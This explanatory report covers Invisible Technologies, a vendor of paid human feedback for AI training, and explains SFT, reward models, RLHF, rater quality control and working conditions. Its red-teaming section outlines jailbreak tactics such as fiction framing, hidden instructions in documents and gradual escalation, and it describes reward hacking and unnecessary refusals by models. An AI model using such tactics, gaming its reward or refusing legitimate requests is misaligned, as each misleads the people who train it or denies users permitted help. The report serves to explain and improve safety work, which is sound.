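# Invisible Technologies and the paid human feedback behind AI alignment training

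## What Invisible Technologies does for AI companies

Invisible Technologies is an outsourcing company in San Francisco that recruits and manages people who help to train AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began using it in 2022, and other developers followed. The workers write good answers for a model to copy and mark which of the model's own answers are better. They also do red-teaming, which means trying to provoke the model into bad answers so that engineers can fix the weakness.

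AI companies need such people because a language model is first trained only to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At this stage, the model can continue almost any passage, but it may respond to a question with four more questions, since questions often come in lists. Nothing in this training particularly favors true statements over plausible ones either. Post-training is all the training after this stage, and it aims to make the model useful and well behaved.

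In its classic form, post-training begins with demonstrations, which are example answers that a person has written or corrected. Engineers train the chatbot to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Writing good answers is slow, though, and most people find it easier to recognise a better answer than to write one. So the chatbot next produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Engineers use many thousands of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good people would find an answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read only a small fraction of the answers that shape the chatbot in this way.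 The reward model scores the rest, and it tends to miss or overvalue the same things people do.

The people who do this work are called raters, although job adverts and news reports also call them annotators, labellers or AI trainers. A vendor is a firm that recruits and manages raters for an AI company. Invisible sells data for both SFT and RLHF. Its sales page, *We train the world's leading AI models*, lists "expert-written demonstrations" under SFT and "thousands of expert comparisons" under RLHF.

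### From restaurant menus to chatbots

Francis Pedraza founded the company in 2015, years before it began training chatbots. At first it used software and remote workers to do fiddly office jobs for other firms. Forbes' *Control Freak* (2025) gives the examples of screening résumés and rewriting product descriptions, which were repetitive but slightly too complicated to automate fully. Few customers wanted the service. By early 2020 four cofounders had left, and Pedraza had gone back to his early investors for more money. In March 2020, the food delivery company DoorDash hired Invisible to enter restaurants' menus and prices. The pandemic had sent demand for takeaway food soaring, DoorDash was racing its rivals to sign up restaurants, and the outsourcing firms that usually did this data entry had closed.

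OpenAI contacted Invisible in the spring of 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT, looking for a partner to supply human feedback for RLHF. In *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers*, a Reuters report, Mukherjee and Tong (2024) quote Pedraza as saying that an early version of ChatGPT would hallucinate, presenting false information as fact, and "you couldn't trust the answer". This is Pedraza's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

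Processing menus and working on a chatbot's answers call for much the same organisation. Somebody has to find a large number of people quickly, divide up the work, hand it out and check the results. That is probably why a firm with no record in AI research could take on the chatbot work. Invisible can be credited only with organising that work. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, the best-known account of how demonstrations and preference pairs work together, relied on raters from other suppliers.

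Invisible gained more clients after OpenAI, though the evidence for them varies. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, and the AI developer AI21 confirmed to Reuters that they were clients. Invisible also named Microsoft, but Microsoft did not confirm it. Forbes reports contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, and Invisible's website displays the logos of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A logo shows that a company bought something from Invisible, but not what it bought, and the same row includes a basketball team, the Charlotte Hornets. A missing logo doesn't prove much either, since OpenAI's isn't there. *Invisible vs Mercor*, Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra, also lists the model developer Mistral and the AI search company Perplexity as clients.

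The new business made the company much larger. According to Forbes, revenue grew from $3 million in 2020 to $134 million in 2024, with a profit of $15 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Asplund gives the same revenue figure for 2024 and estimates $60 million for 2023, which would mean revenue more than doubled in a year.

### Who decides what

Mukherjee and Tong reported for Reuters in September 2024 that OpenAI had a Human Data Team, whose researchers devised experiments, for instance to reduce hallucinations or improve the model's writing style. The researchers then worked with raters from Invisible and other vendors to gather the data. Dozens of experiments ran at any one time, some on OpenAI's software and some on the vendors' own. This account comes from one unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's processes. Pedraza gave a consistent description from Invisible's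 side. A client says what it wants its model to get better at, such as Swedish history or financial modelling, and Invisible hires people with relevant degrees. The client does not have to manage hundreds of raters itself.

Cohere's arrangement seems to have been more mixed. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told Reuters that Cohere employed trainers internally, and the company went to Invisible for more. Zhang had also worked with Invisible's raters himself to find a way of teaching a model to pick out relevant information from a large body of data. Cohere did not yet know exactly what to ask for in that case, and the raters helped it find out.

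In September 2024, Pedraza said Invisible had a workforce of 5,000 people in more than 100 countries, including over 1,000 contract workers on OpenAI's projects. He also said that good training was AI companies' second-largest cost, after computing power. He had an interest in saying so because Invisible sells that training, but if he was right, this would explain why clients watch the spending closely.

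In March 2023, Invisible dropped 31 of the contractors who were training OpenAI's models. Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023) draws on internal messages and a recording of a staff meeting. In the meeting, Kamron Palizban, Invisible's vice president of operations, told staff that OpenAI wanted fewer contractors because its business needs had changed. Many of the dropped contractors had been on projects that did not give OpenAI a high enough return. Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager at Invisible, said the company had chosen whom to drop based on the quality and speed of their work. Many of them could move to another OpenAI team.

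So OpenAI decided how many raters it would pay for and which projects warranted them, and Invisible decided which people stayed. The recording is good evidence of what managers told their staff, but weaker evidence of OpenAI's reasons, which staff heard second-hand. Neither company answered Business Insider's questions. The cut was small compared with the hundreds of Invisible contractors then working on OpenAI's models, and it came after OpenAI had spent six months adding contractors fast. Still, it shows how directly a client's priorities affect the raters. When an AI company no longer thinks a line of research is worthwhile, the human feedback for it stops too, whatever the raters or the vendor think of its value.

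Vendors have some power, since they can refuse work. Sama, another San Francisco firm, ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2022 after learning that its workers in Kenya were reviewing descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, according to a *Time* investigation cited by Business Insider.

Raters have the least say, and how much they have is in legal dispute. In November 2023 Jordan Crowley, who had worked for Invisible as an "Advanced AI Data Trainer" since about May of that year, filed a class action complaint in California, *Crowley v. Invisible Technologies* (2023). Invisible's agreement treated him as an independent contractor, but Crowley argues that he was an employee because the company had "complete control over the manner and means of performance", and that it therefore owed him and others overtime pay and proper breaks. He also alleges that workers had to pay a fee to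 access their wages. These are one side's allegations, but if the description of control is right, a rater at Invisible followed somebody else's procedure throughout and exercised independent judgment only within its limits.

Invisible paid raters as much as $40 an hour in 2024, depending on where they lived and how complex the task was, Mukherjee and Tong found. Its competitor Outlier paid up to $50, and Labelbox paid from $15 for basic topics to $200 for subjects such as quantum physics. Older image-labelling work, mostly in Africa and Asia, had sometimes paid as little as $2. Asplund, an outside analyst, estimates that Invisible charged AI companies $30 to $45 an hour and paid its raters $15 to $20, so about half of the client's money would have reached the rater. The $40 maximum in the Reuters report is twice the top of that pay range, so at least some specialists must have earned much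 more.

### The company since 2025

In January 2025 Invisible Technologies (2025) named Matthew Fitzpatrick chief executive to replace Pedraza. Fitzpatrick had led QuantumBlack Labs, the AI software development arm of the consultancy McKinsey. In September 2025 the company raised $100 million in a round led by a new investment firm, Vanara Capital, bringing its total to $144 million by its own count. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025) attributes that valuation to unnamed people familiar with the deal. A year earlier Pedraza had told Reuters that the company was valued at half a billion dollars, which Reuters could not confirm.

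The company now presents itself as a seller of AI software to large organisations, and training other companies' models is only part of what it offers. Its home page also advertises tools for organising a client's data, building AI agents and testing whether a model is good enough for a particular job. In January 2026 the company announced that it had joined the World Economic Forum, where it hopes to influence how governments and businesses govern AI (Invisible Technologies, 2026).

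Raters find work with Invisible through Meridial, its marketplace for contractors. They create a profile, apply for projects and, if matched to one, sign a statement of work, a short contract that sets out the task, the rate and the expected length. Meridial's *Help center* lists more than 700 engagements across 12 fields. The tasks include writing prompts and answers, ranking responses, red-teaming and, more recently, working on the practice environments in which models learn to carry out tasks. Joining does not guarantee any work, and Meridial states the legal position that Crowley disputes: "You are not an employee of Meridial or Invisible Technologies." Meridial's *Work at the frontier. On your terms* does promise payment for every minute on a project, at a rate that the rater knows beforehand.

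The marketing mostly features doctors, lawyers and scientists, but some of the work doesn't need them. Meridial's *AI Training Generalist (No Prior Experience Needed)*, an undated advert for raters in the United States, offers $20 an hour without health insurance or paid leave, and the contractor supplies the computer. At the upper end of the industry, rates have reached $150 an hour and more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report on competing platforms such as Mercor and Surge. It describes that work as precarious even for the most highly qualified people.

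It is hard to establish how many people Invisible Technologies can call on. The company advertises "24,000+ vetted experts" on its home page and a network of "22M+ experts" on its page about model training. The second number is roughly 900 times the first, so they cannot be counts of the same thing. Neither page defines its figure. The smaller may cover people the company has screened, and the larger people it could contact through databases or partners, but that is a guess. Neither figure measures how many people are rating answers in a given week, which is what would matter to a client or to anyone judging the quality of the feedback.

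The company's most prominent claim, that it has trained more than 80% of the world's leading AI models, also needs care. Invisible Technologies makes the claim about models, but Meridial makes it about "AI model providers". Meridial's version is much easier to meet, because a provider may release many models and a vendor need only have worked on one of them. The figure comes without a list of the models or providers. "Trained" is also a strong word for a vendor that, in the arrangement Reuters describes, supplies people and data while the AI company designs the experiments. Many developers have evidently used Invisible, and the claim may well be true in some sense, but outsiders cannot tell from the figure how much its raters contributed to any one model.

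Neither Invisible nor its clients have published their contracts with each other, or any record of which judgments by Invisible's raters went into which model. OpenAI has published parts of its instructions to raters. Excerpts appear in the InstructGPT paper, whose raters came from other suppliers, and in February 2023 OpenAI released a portion of its guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. Neither document shows what Invisible's raters did on a given project. The contractor who described his work to Business Insider asked to remain anonymous because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Cohere's technical accounts of its post-training are the best public source on how a client of Invisible uses human judgments to train a model. But Cohere has also had its own trainers, and readers cannot tell from its papers which answers and preferences came from Invisible's raters.

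## From a contractor's task to a trained model

In April 2023, Business Insider published an Invisible contractor's account of a normal shift on the OpenAI project. He would open an internal browser, check his team's task list and click on a task such as "Have a conversation about a random topic with browsing disabled". He typed a query, and the model generated four responses. For each one, he selected the types of error he saw from a drop-down menu, such as factual inaccuracies, bad grammar or harassment. He then scored the response from one to seven, with seven meaning "basically perfect". Last, he wrote what a perfect response might have been and submitted the task, which went to OpenAI and to quality checkers at Invisible.

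Engineers can turn the scores into preference pairs and use the written response as a demonstration. They could also use the error labels to find a model's most common mistakes, though OpenAI has not explained how it used the labels.

The mix of writing demonstrations and scoring varied between projects. In an undated advert for a full-time *Senior AI Data Trainer*, paid $15.50 to $20 an hour, Invisible Technologies told applicants that they would spend most of their time writing demonstrations. These were ideal conversations in which the trainer played both the user and the AI. Scoring was secondary on that project.

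### Turning scores into training data

OpenAI has not published how it turned this work into training data, but *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model of that name, describes one method. To teach the model to follow instructions, Cohere used software to generate prompts, mostly about business tasks. A model then wrote two answers to each prompt at different "temperatures", settings that control how random its choice of words is. A rater scored both answers, and the conversation continued this way for several turns. If the higher-scoring answer fell short of the top mark, the rater rewrote it.

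Cohere used the rewrites as demonstrations for SFT, which makes each successive word of the human answer more likely, given the prompt and the words before it. Cohere also made a preference pair from any two answers with different scores, including the rewrites, and dropped the ties. It trained both Command A and the reward model on the same pairs.

Suppose the contractor in the OpenAI task scored the four responses 6, 4, 4 and 2. Four responses make six pairs, but the two 4s tie, which leaves five usable pairs. If his own response ranks above all four, it adds four more, for a total of nine preference pairs, and also serves as a demonstration. This example applies Cohere's rule to OpenAI's task, and OpenAI may well have done something different. Cohere's own two-answer task produces at most three pairs.

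Nine pairs from one task provide less information than nine separate judgments, because they all depend on the same few scores from the same person. If the response that scored 6 contains a false claim the rater missed, three of the nine pairs will train the reward model to prefer the false claim. Converting scores to pairs also discards the size of each difference unless engineers record it, so 6 against 2 becomes the same kind of pair as 6 against 4.

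Cohere bought human feedback from Appen, a much older data vendor, as well as from Invisible. Appen's *How Cohere Scaled Preference-Based Fine-Tuning for Enterprise LLMs* describes a task in which raters chose the better of two answers, could edit it, and explained their choice. Appen supplied 200 people, who worked just over 2,400 hours in 12 weeks, an average of about 12 hours each. They rated answers from a live version of Cohere's Command model, so their feedback addressed mistakes the current model was making. Cohere fine-tuned a production model on the results, though Appen does not specify which version.

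### Training the reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which produces a single number for a whole answer instead of predicting the next word. Cohere trained its reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

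If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, which means the reward model predicts that people would choose A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. A reward therefore shows only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, not whether it is good.

Training compares the prediction with the rater's choice. If the rater preferred A, the prediction was off by 0.27, and training slightly widens the gap between the two rewards. If the rater preferred B, the prediction was off by 0.73, and training moves the rewards in the opposite direction, with a correction almost three times as strong.

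With right-or-wrong labels, this process has no natural stopping point, because the formula only reaches a probability of 1 when the gap is infinite. Cohere instead used soft labels, which are target probabilities. Its most trusted pairs had a label of 0.999, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 6.9, and its most trusted ties had a label of 0.5, which corresponds to no gap. Ties are therefore useful here, even though Cohere dropped them from its instruction-following pairs. Other labels reflected how strongly raters preferred one answer, which recovers some of the information that plain pairs lose.

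Cohere trained the reward model in two stages. The first used about 4 million lower-quality samples that a group of existing reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with smaller and more careful updates. Some of these labels also came from models, but if a model's label conflicted with a human one, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage. Models therefore supplied the final label for more than nine-tenths of the samples, and human judgments had the most influence in the second stage.

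Cost is one likely reason for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $2 to $5 as the typical cost of a human comparison. At that price, 350,000 comparisons would cost $700,000 to $1.75 million, and 4 million would cost at least $8 million.

The reward model also has to learn from each sample in a single pass, because Cohere found that reward models memorise their data and that performance collapsed if they went through the same samples twice. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, so it chose wrongly in about one pair in fourteen. It averaged 72.3% on another test, RMB.

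### Polishing the model

Cohere built Command A by averaging the parameters of six specialist versions, which covered code, mathematics, safety, multiple languages, long texts and answering from supplied documents. The combined model kept most of the specialists' abilities but had some faults, and people would not necessarily like how it wrote. Cohere dealt with both problems in a last stage called polishing.

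Cohere first ran another round of SFT, this time on demonstrations that a model had written. The model produced four answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and Cohere trained on the best one.

In the second step, offline preference training, the model learned from a fixed collection of answer pairs. For each prompt, Cohere treated the answer with the highest reward as the better one and the answer with the lowest as the worse one, leaving out prompts with a poor average reward. It added pairs for which software helped determine the better answer. For example, a correct mathematical solution ranked above an incorrect one, and code that passed all its tests ranked above code that failed. Cohere removed any of these added pairs in which the reward model scored the wrong answer higher. This kept contradictory signals out of training, but it also discarded the cases in which an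 automatic check could have corrected the reward model.

The third step was online RLHF. Here the model wrote two new answers to each prompt as training went on, and the reward model scored them. The aim was to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, which is normally a copy saved before this round of training. In symbols, training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

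J(π) = E[R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

E is an average over prompts x and the model's answers y. R is the reward, and KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π₀. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. When Cohere trained its code specialist, it set β to 0.06 and gave a reward of 1 to code that passed every test. If that model became ten times as likely as the reference to write a particular program, the program would lose 0.06 × ln 10, or about 0.14, from its reward, which is about as much as it would lose by failing one test in seven.

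The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those it learned from. Without it, the model being trained can learn to give strange or empty answers that happen to score well, a problem called reward hacking. Online training is more prone to this because the model keeps producing new kinds of answers. Offline training is less prone to it, but its fixed answers gradually stop resembling what the model writes. Cohere alternated between the two until human preference stopped improving, and found that if one phase made something worse, the next tended to repair it.

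### What polishing changed

Cohere tested the model before and after polishing by comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 800 prompts. Cohere's raters wrote most of the prompts from scratch, with instructions to make them realistic and complex. Each request within a prompt counted towards complexity, so asking for a summary scored 1 and asking for a summary of a certain length scored 2.

Raters saw one prompt and two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could label common faults. Then they chose one of five options: A much better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better or B much better. About 65 raters contributed to each full run. Cohere counted strong and weak preferences equally. It calculated the win rate as wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons, so 50% means the two models are level.

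| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing | Rough sampling error of each rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 43.2% | 50.4% | ±5 points |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4% | 51.4% | ±8 points |
| Code | 300 | 30.0% | 46.8% | ±6 points |

The sampling errors come from the standard formula for a proportion, not from Cohere. For 350 prompts, the formula gives 2 × √(0.25/350), or about 5 points either way. On that basis, the polished model was roughly level with GPT-4o on all three types of prompt. The gain on code is too large to be luck. The other two gains are about as large as chance could produce between two independent tests, but Cohere used a fixed set of prompts, so its comparison is more precise. Over all 800 prompts, the gain averages about 11 points, which is well beyond chance.

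The gain cannot all be credited to human feedback, because polishing also used automatic checks on code, mathematics and instructions. Code, where the tests are most direct, improved the most. The comparison also leaves out any earlier contribution from human feedback, since the unpolished model had already trained on demonstrations and preference pairs.

Invisible's part in Command A is clearest in this testing. According to Invisible's case study *Cohere outperforms competitors in agentic enterprise tasks with Invisible evaluations*, its raters did the blind comparisons of Command A with competing models. Neither company has specified whether the raters also judged the unpolished version. In the same case study, Wojciech Galuba, Cohere's director of data and evaluations, said Invisible had earlier helped train another model, Command R, to hallucinate less.

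The case study also advertises an average win rate of 51.7%, which is probably a mistake. The three human win rates against GPT-4o average 49.5%, and Cohere's report gives 51.7% as Command A's score on Taubench, an automated test in which a model acts as a customer service agent.

Both models in this comparison are now old. Cohere reports in *Introducing Command A+* (2026) that its newer model surpasses every earlier one in the Command series. The outline of the training has changed less, and Cohere still lists SFT and reinforcement learning for Command A+, with data from human annotation, automatic generation and specialised vendors.

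### Red-teaming

The job in Invisible's advert for trainers included red-teaming. Trainers would try to "break" the AI by forcing mistakes, document each break and suggest improvements to the training. Cohere's job advert *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* (July 2026) combines red-teaming with preference ranking in one part-time contract at 30 Canadian dollars an hour. The job requires no degree, and Cohere warns applicants that they may encounter explicit or offensive text.

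A rater might present a forbidden request as fiction or role play, or hide an instruction in a document that the model has to read. The rater might also start with innocent questions and gradually move towards restricted ones, since a model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation may accept it later. If the model can use tools, the rater may give it a vague order and see whether it changes records without permission.

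The rater's notes matter as much as the attack, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and engineers need enough detail to reproduce the failure. Invisible Technologies' *AI red teaming in 2026*, a guide for companies that use AI, recommends recording the exact prompt, the response and the circumstances, then classifying the failure by type and severity. It also advises companies to add the failed prompt to their tests after a fix and run them again. This is sensible general advice, and the closest thing to a red-teaming method that Invisible has published. Invisible also advertises red-teaming by a "dedicated SWAT team" to AI developers, but there seems to be no public account of how that team works or what it found for any named developer.

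A recorded failure can become training data if somebody writes the answer the model should have given. The new answer can serve as a demonstration or form a preference pair with the bad one. Engineers can instead keep the prompt out of training and use it to test later models. Using the same prompt for both makes the test unreliable, because the model may have memorised the right response.

Cohere bought material for both training and safety evaluation from Alice, a firm that specialises in online abuse. Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026) describes two services: red-teaming of particular features and releases, and a supply of annotated risky prompts in many languages. Cohere uses the prompts to train its models, and its head of AI safety, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, called Alice one of the main sources of data for its safety evaluations. She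 also credited the partnership with cutting the time to deal with a problem by 38%, but that figure comes from Alice's sales material, which doesn't explain how it was measured.

A model trained on attacks may learn to refuse anything that looks like a harmful request, because the preferred answer in most of those examples is a refusal. It might turn away a student asking for statistics on violence, or a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process. Cohere therefore balanced the refusals with two kinds of legitimate request: questions about sensitive topics, and harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones in wording or structure. It kept these requests separate from the refusal data so that it could adjust the balance. SFT worked better for making the model safer, while preference training was crucial for limiting unnecessary refusals.

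Cohere measured unnecessary refusals by having people red-team an earlier model, Command R+ Refresh, for legitimate prompts that it wrongly refused. Command A refused 7.1% of the resulting test set, compared with 5.3% for the earlier model. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 170 prompts, which would make the difference only three prompts. Over the same period, the share of safe answers to potentially harmful prompts rose from 30.2% to 70.4%, as judged by another language model. Cohere had made the model much safer with few additional unnecessary refusals, at least on the kinds of prompt that its red-teamers had thought to try.

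## Checking raters' work and handling disagreement

In 2023, the Invisible contractor's finished tasks went to the company's own quality checkers as well as to OpenAI. New raters also had to reach a "bar for certification" before they started, and Business Insider reported that some of the people who lost their places that March were recruits who had missed it. Invisible has not published what the certification tested.

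A vendor's hiring criteria depend on the project. Invisible Technologies' *Quality GenAI data demands human creativity* describes how one manager, Jeremy Tennison, hired about 400 creative writers. Applicants filled out a questionnaire about why they liked writing and what they wrote, and his team picked the most enthusiastic. This method may well find people who write varied prose, but it doesn't show whether they can spot a false claim. Screening also has to be quick. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, Invisible's chief executive, Matthew Fitzpatrick, says a client may want 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable data within a week. Vendors often use AI tools to screen experts at that speed.

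Raters then work from written instructions. Tennison's writers had a style guide that Invisible calls "extremely comprehensive", and his team took their questions to the client's researchers at regular meetings. Even a long guide leaves gaps, so raters can follow it carefully and still score the same answer differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable.

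### Reviewing submitted work

Tennison also hired around 50 quality analysts, or one for every eight writers. At first, one person drafted each piece and an editor corrected it. After several months, his tracking data showed that the drafters had become much better at the task, so he made everyone a drafter. Invisible reports that this improved efficiency. The change also removed the editor's check on each piece, and Invisible gives no error rates from before and after it.

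Reviewers can instead check a sample. Invisible Technologies' job advert *Quality Specialist* (2025) lists spot checks, audits and improvements to the guidelines among the duties. Spot checks are better at finding bad raters than at finding individual mistakes. If a rater makes a mistake in 15% of tasks, a reviewer who checks 20 of them will almost certainly find at least one. If the rate is 5%, the reviewer will find none about a third of the time. In either case, mistakes in the unchecked tasks remain in the data.

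Cohere was stricter with the demonstrations that taught Command A to use software tools such as search engines. Its own annotators wrote them, and different annotators reviewed each one several times. The extra checking makes sense because the model will also learn any wrong step in a demonstration.

Some vendors now automate much of the review. *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), by Invisible's competitor Scale AI, describes AI agents that check every task against the project's rules, while human experts review difficult cases. The agents also look for answers that a language model probably wrote, since a rater can easily paste in a chatbot's work.

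### Asking several people

Cohere decided preferences about tool use by a majority vote of at least three raters. Suppose three raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 42% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five raters, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

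Raters often make the same mistakes. Suppose one item in five contains a convincing falsehood that every rater misses, and each rater gets 94% of the other items right. Each rater is then right 75% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 79% of the time. Adding more raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

A majority vote can also hide the fact that there is no right answer. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a panel of three will choose A only about 65% of the time, so the label depends on who is on the panel. A panel of a thousand would almost always choose A, but the label would not show that 40% of people prefer B.

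Cohere also had three specialists annotate each item in the human safety data against which it checked its automatic judges. One of these was a jury of language models that decided which of two answers was safer, or which was better if both were equally safe. The jury agreed with people 77.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

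Cohere's two figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, as expected for a choice between two answers. The jury's agreement was just over halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is very common. If two raters each call 90% of answers safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17.

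### Why raters disagree

People often disagree about which answer is better. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 study of a helpful and harmless assistant found about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) instead gives 76% for OpenAI and describes the 63% as agreement among Anthropic's annotators. OpenAI screened raters for agreement, while Anthropic looked for good writers, so the higher agreement at OpenAI doesn't prove that its raters were more careful.

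Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and the remedy is to retrain or replace the rater. If the instructions are ambiguous, replacing raters will achieve little until somebody rewrites the instructions, preferably with examples of difficult cases. When raters' values differ, there is no error to correct, so the client has to decide whose judgment to use or record the split. With soft labels like Cohere's, a reward model can learn that 60% of people prefer an answer instead of learning that the answer is simply better.

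In a study of unethical persuasion by a sales chatbot, researchers asked a small team of Invisible's raters to play customers with different motives and priorities, but the raters kept returning to their own perspectives. Even by following instructions carefully, a few people could not represent a varied population.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked the same 100 people to rate 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits, so a rater's background would be a poor guide to any particular score. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

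### Removing inconsistent raters

Invisible's managers said in 2023 that they had used "quality" and "throughput" to decide which contractors to keep on OpenAI's projects. Somebody has to judge quality, whereas throughput is easy to count. Invisible argues that vendors who pay by the task encourage people to rush. Its marketplace, Meridial, pays by the minute, which should help, though a throughput target can also make people rush. Invisible tracked the word counts and completed tasks of Tennison's writers.

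Consistency looks like a more objective measure. Ghafouri and colleagues examined it in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person had given the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

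The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive. They attributed four other cases to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common inconsistency is.

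PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Across three pairs of these prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are a small sample, and one researcher judged which pairs were equivalent.

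The researchers then gave each rater an inconsistency score. For each topic, such as self-harm, they divided the variation in the person's ratings by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers also simulated votes by panels of five, with a rating of 50 dividing harmless from harmful. Their main finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

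That percentage is hard to match with the paper's own counts. Its appendix reports that labels flipped on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent raters voted. The published figure may combine the two comparisons, which total 28 flips (18.7%), or it may come from a smaller set of prompts. Even 11% would be a substantial effect for a routine cleaning step.

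The filter may have removed careful raters as well as noisy ones, because prompts on one topic can range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for a method looks inconsistent by this measure, but may be reading more carefully than one who scores every question about self-harm at 90. Random guessing would pull a rater's average towards the middle of the scale, so noise could still explain part of the 13-point gap.

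Age, gender, race, education and politics did little to predict inconsistency, so the filter probably didn't remove one demographic group. But it left a stricter panel, and a reward model trained on that panel's labels would probably be stricter too, even if nobody intended it. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

Repeating items is a fairer test because it can catch guessing without penalising lenient raters. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

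Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why such self-consistency checks can work better than comparing raters with an expert. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer A. A careful rater and a careful expert will then agree only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. Telling the careful rater from the guesser would take roughly 150 checks. If careful raters repeat their own answers 90% of the time, fewer than ten repeated items might be enough. These numbers are illustrative, and the method has a weakness, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass.

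Liu and colleagues also ask how an employer should base pay on the checks. They compare a simple threshold bonus, which pays a fixed extra amount for good enough work, with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They prove that the employer's loss, compared with the ideal result, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the threshold bonus, where n is the number of checks, and faster, in proportion to 1/n, when pay rises with quality. Four times as many checks would cut the loss to slightly under half with the threshold bonus and to a quarter with pay that rises with quality. This result comes from a mathematical model, and real raters may respond differently. Invisible's fixed rate, with removal for poor work, is closer to the threshold scheme.

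### Working conditions

Some bad data comes from how vendors and clients organise the work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. 87% of those surveyed said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Of those with an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their work.

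Median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The figures combine workers from different employers, with no separate result for Invisible, so they do not show what its raters experienced.

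Still, the survey suggests how conditions can affect a model. A rater who runs out of time may guess, and a majority vote can remove some of the resulting errors. Poor training is harder to correct because it can teach everyone the same wrong rule. The raters will then agree with each other and repeat their answers when they see an item again. Replacing them won't help if the next group gets the same training.

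### What clients can check

Fitzpatrick told Fast Company that AI companies quite commonly buy data from several vendors and compare the results. They can train a model on each batch and test which model improves more. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's performance is a slow and noisy measure of any one rater's work, but it should be more useful for comparing large batches.

Scale AI, a data vendor, says that AI developers accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This suggests that its clients are mostly satisfied, but the figure also depends on how carefully they check the data.

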